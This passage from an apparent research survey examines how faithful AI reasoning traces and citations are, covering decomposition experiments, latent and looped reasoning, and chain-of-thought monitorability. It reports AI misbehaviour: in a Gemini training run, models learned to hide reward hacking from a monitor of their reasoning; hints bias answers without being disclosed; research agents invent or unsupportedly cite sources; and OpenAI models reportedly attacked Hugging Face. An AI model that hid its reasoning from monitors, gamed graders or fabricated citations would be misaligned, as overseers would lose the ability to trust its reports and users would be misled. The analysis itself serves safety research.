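The 33.6% may also be partly an effect of the prompt. In factored decomposition, the instructions for the final call describe the sub-answers as carefully selected for accuracy and tell the model to "defer to them on all matters". The other two methods had no such instruction. That instruction can't explain why one-context decomposition reached 28.7%, but it might explain the remaining five points. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) had a similar problem with a model that writes out how it resolves conflicts between retrieved documents and its own knowledge. A planted mistake cut accuracy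 from 78.1% to 28.0%, which was worse than deleting the later steps (32.6%). The paper therefore treats its mistake-test result as a likely upper limit on how much the reasoning contributed. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that measuring a chain of thought's causal effect alters that effect.

A high score also doesn't mean that the reasoning is informative. One worked example in the factored prompt, a question about whether Michael Jackson came from the United States, has only one sub-question, which repeats the original wording. Corrupting the answer to that sub-question would almost certainly change the final answer, but an auditor who read the sub-answer would learn nothing about how the model reached it.

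A separate test cut the reasoning short to measure how much of it the model needed to reach its usual answer. Factored decomposition scored 20.5, one-context decomposition 11.7 and chain of thought 10.8, with higher scores meaning more reliance on the reasoning. The advantage of one-context decomposition over chain of thought therefore comes almost entirely from the corruption test.

### Biased prompts

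The biased-prompt figures average two tests that gave very different results. In the first, the user says they think a particular answer is correct, and that answer is always wrong. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with one-context decomposition and 9.2 with factored decomposition. In the second, every worked example in the prompt had "A" as its correct answer. Accuracy barely changed with any of the three methods (−1.2, −2.8 and +2.1 points, in the same order), and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the gain to noise. The evidence that factored decomposition resists bias therefore comes almost entirely from the first test.

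The model never mentioned either bias in the reasoning examined, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the bias affected its answers without appearing in its reasoning. But the test detects only influences that researchers think to plant, and only when they push the model towards wrong answers. Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, and that objection applies here too.

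Subtracting these losses from the ordinary scores gives accuracy under a wrong suggestion of about 65% for chain of thought, 57% for one-context decomposition and 73% for factored decomposition. Factored decomposition is therefore more accurate than chain of thought under a wrong suggestion, though it is less accurate ordinarily. If more than about 35% of questions came with a wrong suggestion and the rest came with none, it would be the most accurate method overall. But real users also make correct suggestions, and a method that ignores them would benefit less from them.

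### What isolation keeps out

In factored decomposition, the call that looks up when The Shins formed doesn't include a user's remark about the answer. The remark is included in the planning call and the final call, which is probably why the method still lost 9.2 points.

Isolation also keeps out useful context. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the planning call sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own, and sometimes sent out the same unanswerable sub-question again. In the Harrow Foods example, a call that received only "What is £45m as a share of £450m?" couldn't be influenced by the remark about the pleased finance director, but it also couldn't notice the warehouse sale.

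An extra experiment shows that lost context can look like good judgment. Users introduced themselves and their views before asking about philosophy, politics or language technology. An impartial model should disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition, compared with 4.7% with chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count this as greater faithfulness, because the model had discussed the users' views openly in its reasoning and the sub-questions had probably failed to pass those views on.

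*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar trade-off inside models. An intervention that made models less likely to adopt a user's false claims also made them less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

One-context decomposition did better than chain of thought on corrupted reasoning and worse on biased prompts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had expected it to reduce bias. A plausible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that the question-and-answer format ties the final answer closely to the sub-answers, but the user's remark is still in the context when the model writes them. If the remark biases a sub-answer, that bias carries through to the final answer just as a planted mistake does.

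This affects the paper's trade-off curve between accuracy and faithfulness, which uses the average of the rescaled faithfulness measures. One-context decomposition falls in the middle on both axes. For an auditor who cared only about undisclosed influences, it would be worse than chain of thought on both accuracy and faithfulness, so it would drop off the curve and leave only two points.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure how much stray influence there is between steps within a single context. For each step $A_i$, they identify the earlier steps $\sigma(A_i)$ that it logically needs. They then compare how strongly the model's choice of that step depends on those and on the other earlier steps. With $q$ for the question, $I$ for mutual information (how much one thing helps to predict another), and the final answer counted as the last step,

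$$D_1=\sum_i I\big(A_i;\,A_{<i}\setminus\sigma(A_i)\mid q,\sigma(A_i)\big),\qquad D_2=\sum_i I\big(A_i;\,\sigma(A_i)\mid q\big),$$

$$\text{unfaithfulness}=\frac{D_1}{D_1+D_2}.$$

For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share was about 18% on a set of mathematics problems and 26% on questions that combine several facts. Factored decomposition removes this kind of dependence from the sub-answers, because each call receives only what the planning call copied into its sub-question, which also hides $q$.

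### Later comparisons

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated both halves of the 2023 comparison on current reasoning models. The 2023 figure for chain of thought is a poor guide to these models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed steps from the reasoning of 16 recent models and found that the effect varied widely with how developers had trained them.

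Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, come closest on accuracy. They gave nine models 1,433 factual questions without access to search. The models answered directly, worked through a list of sub-questions in one context, or answered each sub-question in isolation. Simple averages over the six datasets for four of the models are:

| Model | Direct | One context | Isolated |
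|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | 62.0% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | 51.7% | 51.6% |

For GPT-5.1, isolation lowered the score by 3.9 points compared with answering everything in one context, almost the same as the 3.8-point loss in 2023. The tasks differ enough that the match is partly luck. Bad planning can't explain the newer loss, because Madhwal and colleagues checked every list of sub-questions by hand. The loss was 8.2 points on MuSiQue, the hardest dataset, and less than one point on Bamboogle. For Llama, splitting the question helped a great deal, and isolation barely lowered the score.

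Madhwal and colleagues suggest that some correct direct answers come from shortcuts, since a model can get the final answer right while failing on the facts that should lead to it. If so, some of the accuracy lost through isolation was never available to an auditable system, because the model had no correct steps to show.

They found another use for decomposition in auditing, though they did not test faithfulness. When a model's direct answer disagreed with its decomposed answer, the direct answer was often wrong. On Bamboogle, disagreement with the one-context version caught 90% of Llama's errors, compared with 37% when Llama was asked whether it was sure. This check works even if the written steps did not produce the direct answer. But it used nearly six times as many tokens as answering once, and it misses errors that a model repeats under both methods. On the CRAG dataset, it caught only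 about 40% of GPT-5.1's errors.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues hoped that training might remove the trade-off, but results so far are modest. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to write helpful sub-questions, which improved accuracy, but a solver that received them throughout its training came to rely on them too heavily. Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to depend less on irrelevant earlier steps. Its unfaithfulness on the mathematics problems was 17.3% before training and rose to 19.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 18.3% with their best version, with no loss of accuracy. Their method therefore limited the increase but did not make the model more faithful than it was originally. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) studied a different technique, majority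 voting over repeated answers, and reports a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness for Claude Opus 4.5, based on 100 problems and a single faithfulness test.

Isolation may also help today's reasoning models in a way that the 2023 experiment could not have shown. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) found that models think less about a problem when their context contains unrelated material. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved 73.8% of olympiad problems when given one at a time, but 64.0% when each prompt contained two. Rodionov and colleagues also deleted the last 64 tokens of a Qwen3 model's nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue. The model ended its reasoning there in 21% of cases when it saw only the problem, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first. The reasoning mentioned the irrelevant text only to dismiss it briefly, so a reader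 would not have known that the text was cutting the model's checks short.

Many current agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents with separate contexts, and some fixed workflows restrict the information given to each model call. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that delegation did not consistently beat a single agent at web search. The main agent often had no information about whether a search had failed or which sources supported an answer, so it struggled to judge the sub-agents' results. Passing on the sub-agents' complete traces could fix this, but it would lengthen the main agent's context, which delegation was meant to keep short.

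Information can also be lost on the way from the main agent to its sub-agents. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where AI agents build other agents, the main agent had a required detail but left it out of every instruction to its sub-agents in 29 of 292 builds. Among builds for compliance review, those with this omission scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. A sub-agent that inherits the main agent's whole context avoids such gaps, but it also inherits outdated conclusions. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) found that this harmed some smaller models, which acted on conclusions the main agent had already abandoned, even though the evidence they had contained the right answer.

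## Written reasoning against reasoning that stays inside the model

A model that reasons step by step passes text to itself, much as sub-agents pass text to one another. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, neural networks that produce text one token at a time. For each token, information goes once through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how much step-by-step computation the model can do before it chooses the token. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad, where the model writes down the result of one step and reads it back as input for the next.

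*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by researchers from most of the leading AI companies and several safety institutes. Its case for reading this text rests partly on the same limit. Inside a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. It can get back to the earlier layers only as a written token, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, which is a weaker basis for monitoring because the model could do the incriminating part without writing it down. Even on hard tasks, the argument implies only that some of the reasoning is in the text.

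Latent reasoning removes the text. In Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues released in December 2024, the model takes the vector from its last layer, a list of numbers that would normally determine the next word, and feeds it straight back in as the next input. If $x$ is the question, $s_k$ the $k$-th written step and $h_k$ the $k$-th vector, then

$$\text{written:}\quad s_k \sim p(s_k \mid x, s_{<k}), \qquad\qquad \text{latent:}\quad h_k = f(h_{k-1}).$$

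A vector can hold much more information than a word. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers could in principle hold 65,536 bits. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (2025), a survey of the field, argues that forcing continuous reasoning into a fixed vocabulary inevitably loses information. A vector can also keep several possible next steps open, whereas writing a word commits the model to one. Text has the advantage that an auditor can read it, store it and edit it to see what changes.

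### Arithmetic and search

The best-known comparison used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) reports Hao and colleagues' results on three tasks. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA ask whether something belongs to a category, given rules such as "every cat is a mammal", and ProsQA has more chains of rules that don't lead to the answer. Average token counts are in brackets.

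| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Latent reasoning (Coconut) | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| No reasoning | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |

Zou and colleagues explain the pattern by how firmly each method commits. Writing a word works like rounding. If a small disturbance in the model's vectors doesn't change which word comes out, the next step starts clean. A latent reasoner passes the disturbance on. Suppose each step adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the vector's $d$ entries, and one step can magnify an existing error by a factor of at most $L$. After $M$ steps, the expected squared distance from the noise-free vector $h_M^*$ can reach

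$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_M-h_M^{*}\rVert^{2} \;\le\; \frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^{2}}\; d\,\sigma^{2}.$$

The error can grow exponentially if $L$ is above 1 and levels off if $L$ is below 1. Reasoning that stays inside the model therefore hurts arithmetic, where even a small error makes the answer wrong, but helps search, which benefits from keeping options open. This mechanism is plausible, but the theory favors written reasoning. It proves only that written reasoning is immune to disturbances too small to change a word, which is true by definition. Real models do write down wrong numbers.

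The ProsQA result also means less than it first seemed to. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, reproduced it with GPT-2 (98.0% for Coconut, 74.2% for written reasoning), but with the larger Llama 3.2 1B the scores were much closer, at 97.6% and 95.2%. When they cut the latent reasoning short, the models almost always gave the same answer on both logic tasks, even with no latent steps.

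Coconut had learned from worked solutions during training, but the model that answered without reasoning had not. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained single models on identical data to answer with latent reasoning, with written reasoning, and with no reasoning. On ProsQA, Coconut scored the same with and without latent steps, and CODI, another latent method, scored within 0.4 points. This suggests that Coconut's 97.0% owes little to a search through vectors while answering. GPT-2 still scored 6 to 7 points lower on ProsQA when it wrote out its reasoning. On arithmetic, written reasoning, which people can read, beat latent reasoning by 3.5 to 29.3 points, depending on the model and the method.

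### Looped transformers

Earlier latent methods fell further behind written reasoning as models grew. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, nearly closed the gap at 3 billion parameters. A looped transformer sends information through the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. Their version, LOTUS, puts 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, with one block for each expected step of the solution. The model processes all the positions at once and refines them over six loops. Training minimizes

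$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}},$$

where the first term penalizes wrong answers and the second penalizes each position whose vector doesn't predict the matching word of a correct worked solution. When the trained model answers a question, it works from the vectors and never turns them into words.

| Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K | Right answers | Thinking time per question |
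|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, as equations | 71.5% | 339 ms |
| LOTUS, trained on equations | 70.0% | 133 ms |
| Written reasoning, in sentences | 68.4% | 964 ms |
| LOTUS, trained on sentences | 68.1% | 141 ms |

The best earlier latent method that Fan and colleagues ran at this size scored 62.3%. On three other sets of math problems, LOTUS averaged 63.9% and written reasoning averaged 62.1%.

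With reasoning in sentences, the two methods' scores are statistically tied, so the capability cost is the extra time that readable reasoning takes. It needs about 820 more milliseconds per question, or 6.9 times as much thinking time. But LOTUS doesn't save computation in the same proportion. It runs 150 positions through the model six times, which is 900 evaluations, while a short solution written as equations needs roughly 30. LOTUS is faster because a graphics chip can handle the positions in parallel. Fan and colleagues timed it on one chip answering one question at a time, and the advantage could be much smaller on a server whose chips are already full of other users' requests.

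Six blocks are enough for 99% of GSM8K problems, but current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, and nobody knows whether the method would extend to them. The method also depends on written reasoning for its training, and the looped model scored 63.3% without the worked solutions.

### Turning the vectors back into words

LOTUS learned from words, so its vectors stay close to them. When Fan and colleagues passed the vectors through the model's output layer, the most likely word matched the worked solution 70.9% of the time.

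Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried something similar with Coconut and CODI, whose training ties the vectors to words less directly. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in order among the most likely words for successive vectors, which is consistent with the model computing the two products and adding them. For 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems that the models got right, depending on the model, a search through the ten most likely words for each vector found a complete correct solution.

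That search needs the correct solution in advance, which an auditor may not have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also generated candidate steps from the vectors, changed the question, and checked whether the decoded values changed as those steps predicted. This test confirmed a line of reasoning for most right answers but only a minority of wrong ones. An auditor could treat a failure to find reasoning as a warning, but would usually get no explanation of the mistake. The method also requires access to the model's vectors, and outsiders often can't see even the raw text.

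### Whether a leading model has made the switch

By early December 2026, no leading developer was publicly known to have replaced written reasoning with latent reasoning in a deployed model, but developers keep most details of their architectures secret, so one may have done so without disclosing it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, comes closest. Two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique improved the model's performance but also made it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, described the technique as recurrent depth (also called looping) in part of the model.

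Astra still writes a chain of thought, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes nearly 30 pages to how well monitors can use it. OpenAI researchers told critics that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. According to Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra can do somewhat more computation between words than older models, but it can't reason indefinitely in vectors as Coconut could.

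The system card acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that looping is the cause. He thinks stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write out less reasoning. In the GPT-5.6 family, Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody called Sol less interpretable for using fewer. This explanation is reasonable, but outsiders can't test it without knowing how much Astra loops. A shorter record also gives an auditor less to work with, whatever the cause.

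Hashim reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the think tank AI Policy Network, called OpenAI's own use of the technique "potentially reckless". He pointed out that reading chains of thought was among the few ways investigators could reconstruct a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. Korbak and colleagues had suggested that a developer who adopts an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought should document the decision in the system card. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was one of their co-authors.

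Developers also have commercial reasons to keep the reasoning in text. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists the business value of readable reasoning and the inefficiency of training models whose steps depend on one another's vectors, because those steps can't run in parallel.

Redwood Research, a safety group, has proposed a way to measure such changes without disclosing a whole design. Its *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on work at Google DeepMind and estimates how much step-by-step computation an architecture allows without written output. Models that reason in writing already do some work without writing it down. Redwood's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes,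 and the equivalent time for frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

### Whether the text drives the answer

A model that can solve a three-minute problem without writing out its reasoning might do so and then write plausible steps anyway. The same could happen in any system that displays its reasoning, including some driving models. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three explanations of why models do better when they write before answering.

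| What does the work | Evidence for it | Evidence it can't easily explain |
|---|---|---|
| The written text | In some systems, software computes the answer from the written steps, so the text has to matter | Models often leave decisive influences out of ordinary reasoning |
| Extra computation of any kind | On some tasks, models keep much of the benefit when meaningless filler replaces the words | Particular internal states predict and change answers |
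| The model's internal states | These states can indicate whether an answer will be right before the text does, and adjusting a few internal features can improve reasoning without any text | On some tasks, meaningful written steps do control the result |

Wang concludes that researchers should assume by default that reasoning happens mainly in internal states and that the text reflects it only partially. This position would be weaker if experiments with equal computation repeatedly showed that editing the text changes answers more than editing internal states does, or that extra computation alone produces the same gains.

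Wang acknowledges that few existing experiments hold computation equal, and part of the case for internal states has since weakened. Wang cites latent reasoning's success on search-like tasks as evidence that it is a working mechanism, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the latent steps contributed almost nothing to that success on ProsQA. Their models still solved the puzzles without writing out any reasoning, which fits the broader claim that much of the work can happen inside a single pass.

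The disagreement with Korbak and colleagues is also smaller than Wang's title suggests. Wang accepts that text can be an essential part of the reasoning when a task requires long intermediate work, and Korbak and colleagues expect monitoring to be most reliable on those same tasks. Korbak and colleagues also say that the text is incomplete and recommend monitoring it as one safety layer among several. The practical difficulty for an auditor is telling whether a particular answer came from such a task.

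### Contradicting an agent's first step

*Project Ariadne* tried to find out by applying its step-replacement test to an agent based on GPT-4o. A critic model reversed the logic of the first reasoning step, and the agent worked out a new answer from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the similarity $S$ of the two answers from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness score was

$$\phi = 1 - S(a, a^{*}),$$

with $a$ for the original answer and $a^*$ for the new one. The study counted a violation when the contradiction was strong but the answers stayed very similar.

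| Type of question | Average faithfulness score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the first step was altered to deny that people cause global warming, but the agent's final answer was almost the same as before, with a similarity of 0.97. *Project Ariadne* calls such traces "reasoning theater", in which the answer comes from the model's stored knowledge and the written steps do not determine it.

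The difference between mathematics and factual questions is plausible, since a model can recall a well-known fact but usually has to work out a sum. The charge of theater is harder to support. *Project Ariadne* reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original conclusion. If the new trace says the first step was mistaken and explains why, it may accurately describe how the agent reached its answer. A user would also want an agent to reject a false premise about the climate. The test would be more informative if it scored openly corrected steps separately from ignored ones, and if it included harmless edits for comparison, as Pan and Pan's tests do.

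The numbers are also unreliable. The experiment altered only the first step, which gave the agent the most room to recover. The study describes a set of 500 questions but reports its overall violation rate, 77%, for 30 audited traces. The category rates of 92% and 96% require at least 12 and 23 traces, or 35 in total, so the category figures can't all come from those 30. GPT-4o is also an older model, without the long reasoning training that later models receive. The study is better evidence that agents can recover from a planted mistake than of how often their ordinary reasoning misleads.

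### A penalty on written reasoning

A developer who wants a model's written reasoning to stay informative may have to avoid rewarding or punishing it during training. Reasoning models learn mostly from rewards for their final results. Korbak and colleagues note that this puts little direct pressure on the reasoning to look good, so a model may write down intentions that it would hide in its answer. Direct pressure on the reasoning could lead the model to leave those intentions out.

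Google accidentally ran such an experiment. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, where a model satisfies the grader without doing the task properly, also reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model.

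During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, open discussion stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

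If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Hacking-related terms fell much more, which suggests that the model also learned to describe its remaining open shortcuts in less obvious words. A developer who monitored only those terms would have thought the problem had more than halved when it had probably grown.

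Google gives this run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Judging by this case, developers lose little by forgoing the penalty, because it didn't reduce the shortcuts. Other kinds of pressure might be more useful, such as rewarding each valid step as well as the final answer, or rewarding brevity, which saves computing time. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising the reasoning could make models substantially safer, and they accept that a developer might reasonably trade a little monitorability for a large improvement. No published comparison appears to measure how much a leading model loses when its developer gives up such training.

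### When ordinary training makes reasoning more informative

Training on results alone sometimes improves the text without anyone asking for it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with rewards only for correct answers and proper format. To measure how informative the reasoning was, they planted hints in questions and had another language model judge from the reasoning whether a hint had affected the answer. The score is

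$$\text{monitorability} = \text{true-positive rate} \times \text{true-negative rate}.$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the affected answers and clears 80% of the others gives a score of 0.64. Averaged over the two models and a selection of science, code and general questions, the gains were:

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
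| All types together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures use the best point in the first 300 steps, so a developer who stopped at a fixed step would probably gain less. Averages also hide some losses. When the Qwen3 model trained only on science, its reasoning became slightly less informative on science questions and much less informative on code.

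Tasks that require a model to follow precise instructions helped most. Training on them for 600 steps, after 600 steps on the other types, raised the best score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3 and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the DeepSeek model. But the second stage takes extra computation, and instruction-following data alone did not steadily improve general ability, while the other types did. Higher ability didn't reliably make the reasoning more informative. Letting the models write more in training sometimes improved their performance but reduced the gain in monitorability, and very hard training problems produced almost no gain.

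Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to more predictable responses and greater attention to the prompt. They did not find that answers had come to depend more on the written reasoning. The training therefore helped with traces that omit a decisive influence, but not with traces that have no effect on the answer.

Harder test questions consistently came with less informative reasoning. Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard tasks force a model to think in text can still hold, because it applies to the long work of solving a problem. A model that copies a hinted answer can skip that work and needs very little reasoning, however hard the question is.

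## Answers and research reports with cited sources

For factual questions, which may need little written reasoning, AI products usually offer a different kind of record by linking statements to documents that the reader can open.

### From query to citation

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program turns the user's question into a search query, finds matching passages in a document collection or on the web, and puts the best ones in the model's context. The model then drafts an answer and cites the passage each statement supposedly came from. A research agent repeats this many times and writes a long report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how leading open-source agents divide the work. Searchers compress the pages they find, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

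A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, because it doesn't support the sentence, or because the model didn't rely on it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call support "correctness" and reserve "faithfulness" for citations that also reflect real reliance. If $A$ is the set of retrieved documents, a citation of document $a_j$ for statement $s$ is faithful when

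$$a_j \in A, \qquad a_j \text{ supports } s, \qquad a_j \text{ causally affected } s.$$

If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so, the citation is correct even if the model chose the answer first and found the page afterward. The reader sees the same sentence and link in both cases.

### What retrieval adds and what citing costs

The capability cost of citing is the difference in performance between a system that retrieves and cites sources and the same system when it only retrieves them. A gain from searching the web doesn't show that citing has no capability cost, because a system can search and then answer without naming its sources.

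*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured part of the gain from retrieval. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote research reports with web search, then each revised its own reports with search turned off. GPT-5 graded the results against expert-written rubrics.

| Version | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 68.3 | 64.4 |
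| Revised with no added material | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Revised with the full text of the cited documents | +4.1 | +9.7 |
| Revised with extracts for and against the main claims | +4.4 | +12.0 |

Reading the documents therefore added about 4 points to Luna's score and 9 to Sonnet 5's, beyond the effect of revising. Both models had already searched before writing the originals, so the gain over no retrieval at all would probably be larger. But public benchmarks can exaggerate such gains. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines how web searches inflate scores by turning up the benchmark's own answers.

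The evidence on citing is more limited. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) reports that models answered less accurately after fine-tuning on examples with citations than on the same examples without them. It suggests that the citation markers distracted the models from the content, and it offers a training method that reduces the problem. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), a baseline that cited loosely did better on yes-or-no questions than versions with stricter citation rules, which retried invalid citations up to three times and then replied that they couldn't answer from the documents. The paper doesn't credit the baseline for its extra correct answers because they lacked sources, which is reasonable for its purpose, but losing those answers is part of the capability cost.

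Hirsch and colleagues found no loss in report quality when they added one instruction to AI-Q, Nvidia's open-source research agent: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The quality score stayed at 52.6 on a benchmark that removes citation formatting before the reports are judged. The share of claims with a supporting citation rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, but the rise is uncertain because the standard errors are three to four points. AI-Q already cited its sources, so the experiment measured only the cost of a stricter citation requirement.

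No controlled comparison appears to have measured the whole capability cost of citations by running a current leading model on the same retrieved pages with and without them. The results so far suggest that the loss can be small, and that its size depends largely on what the system does with claims it can't source. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), a small model told to answer only from five supplied passages declined 17% to 37% of questions, depending on the dataset. It could presumably have answered some of them correctly from memory.

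Citing also takes time. *Citation Failure* (2025) notes that a system needs several model calls if it picks its evidence before writing or adds citations afterwards. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found that adding citations afterwards covered more of the answer, while citing during writing was more precise but slower. But citations added afterwards can't be faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense, just as a solution rewritten after the fact can't show how the solver found it.

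### Whether the source exists

Anyone can test whether a link works, without access to the model. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked links from ten commercial systems of 2025. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links failed to load. They classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of the page, which was true of 3% to 13% of each system's links. A dead link to a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

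The two research agents in the comparison invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. Most of that gap came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, which invented 13.3%. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, and most of its dead links led to pages that had once existed.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds.

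### Whether the source supports the sentence

Published scores for citation support vary widely. Rao and colleagues cite a range of 78% to 94% for commercial systems on *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of 100 research questions, and a best score of 65% for citation quality on another benchmark, DRACO. Perplexity's agent scored 90% on *DeepResearch Bench* with about 31 supported citations per report, and Gemini's scored 81% with about 111. Those averages imply roughly 3 unsupported citations per report for Perplexity and 25 for Gemini.

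*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested newer models and found lower scores. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 77% of its citations passing a fact check, while OpenAI's models ranged from 39% to 59% and Google's from 45% to 49%. Providers whose models gave more citations tended to have lower pass rates. On another benchmark, *O-Researcher* (2026) reports that its own model had the highest precision, at 51%, ahead of commercial agents from OpenAI and Perplexity.

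Much of the disagreement comes from what each benchmark counts. Citation precision is the share of a report's citations that support the statements they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a source that have a sound one. When Hirsch and colleagues measured both on the same AI-Q reports, precision was 87.6% and recall was 64.5%. A system can score well on precision by citing only its safest statements. The benchmarks also use different questions, model versions and judges, and a judge that accepts any page on the right topic will pass citations that a stricter one rejects. *DeepResearch Bench* used a Gemini model to extract and judge the cited statements, including those by Google's own agent.

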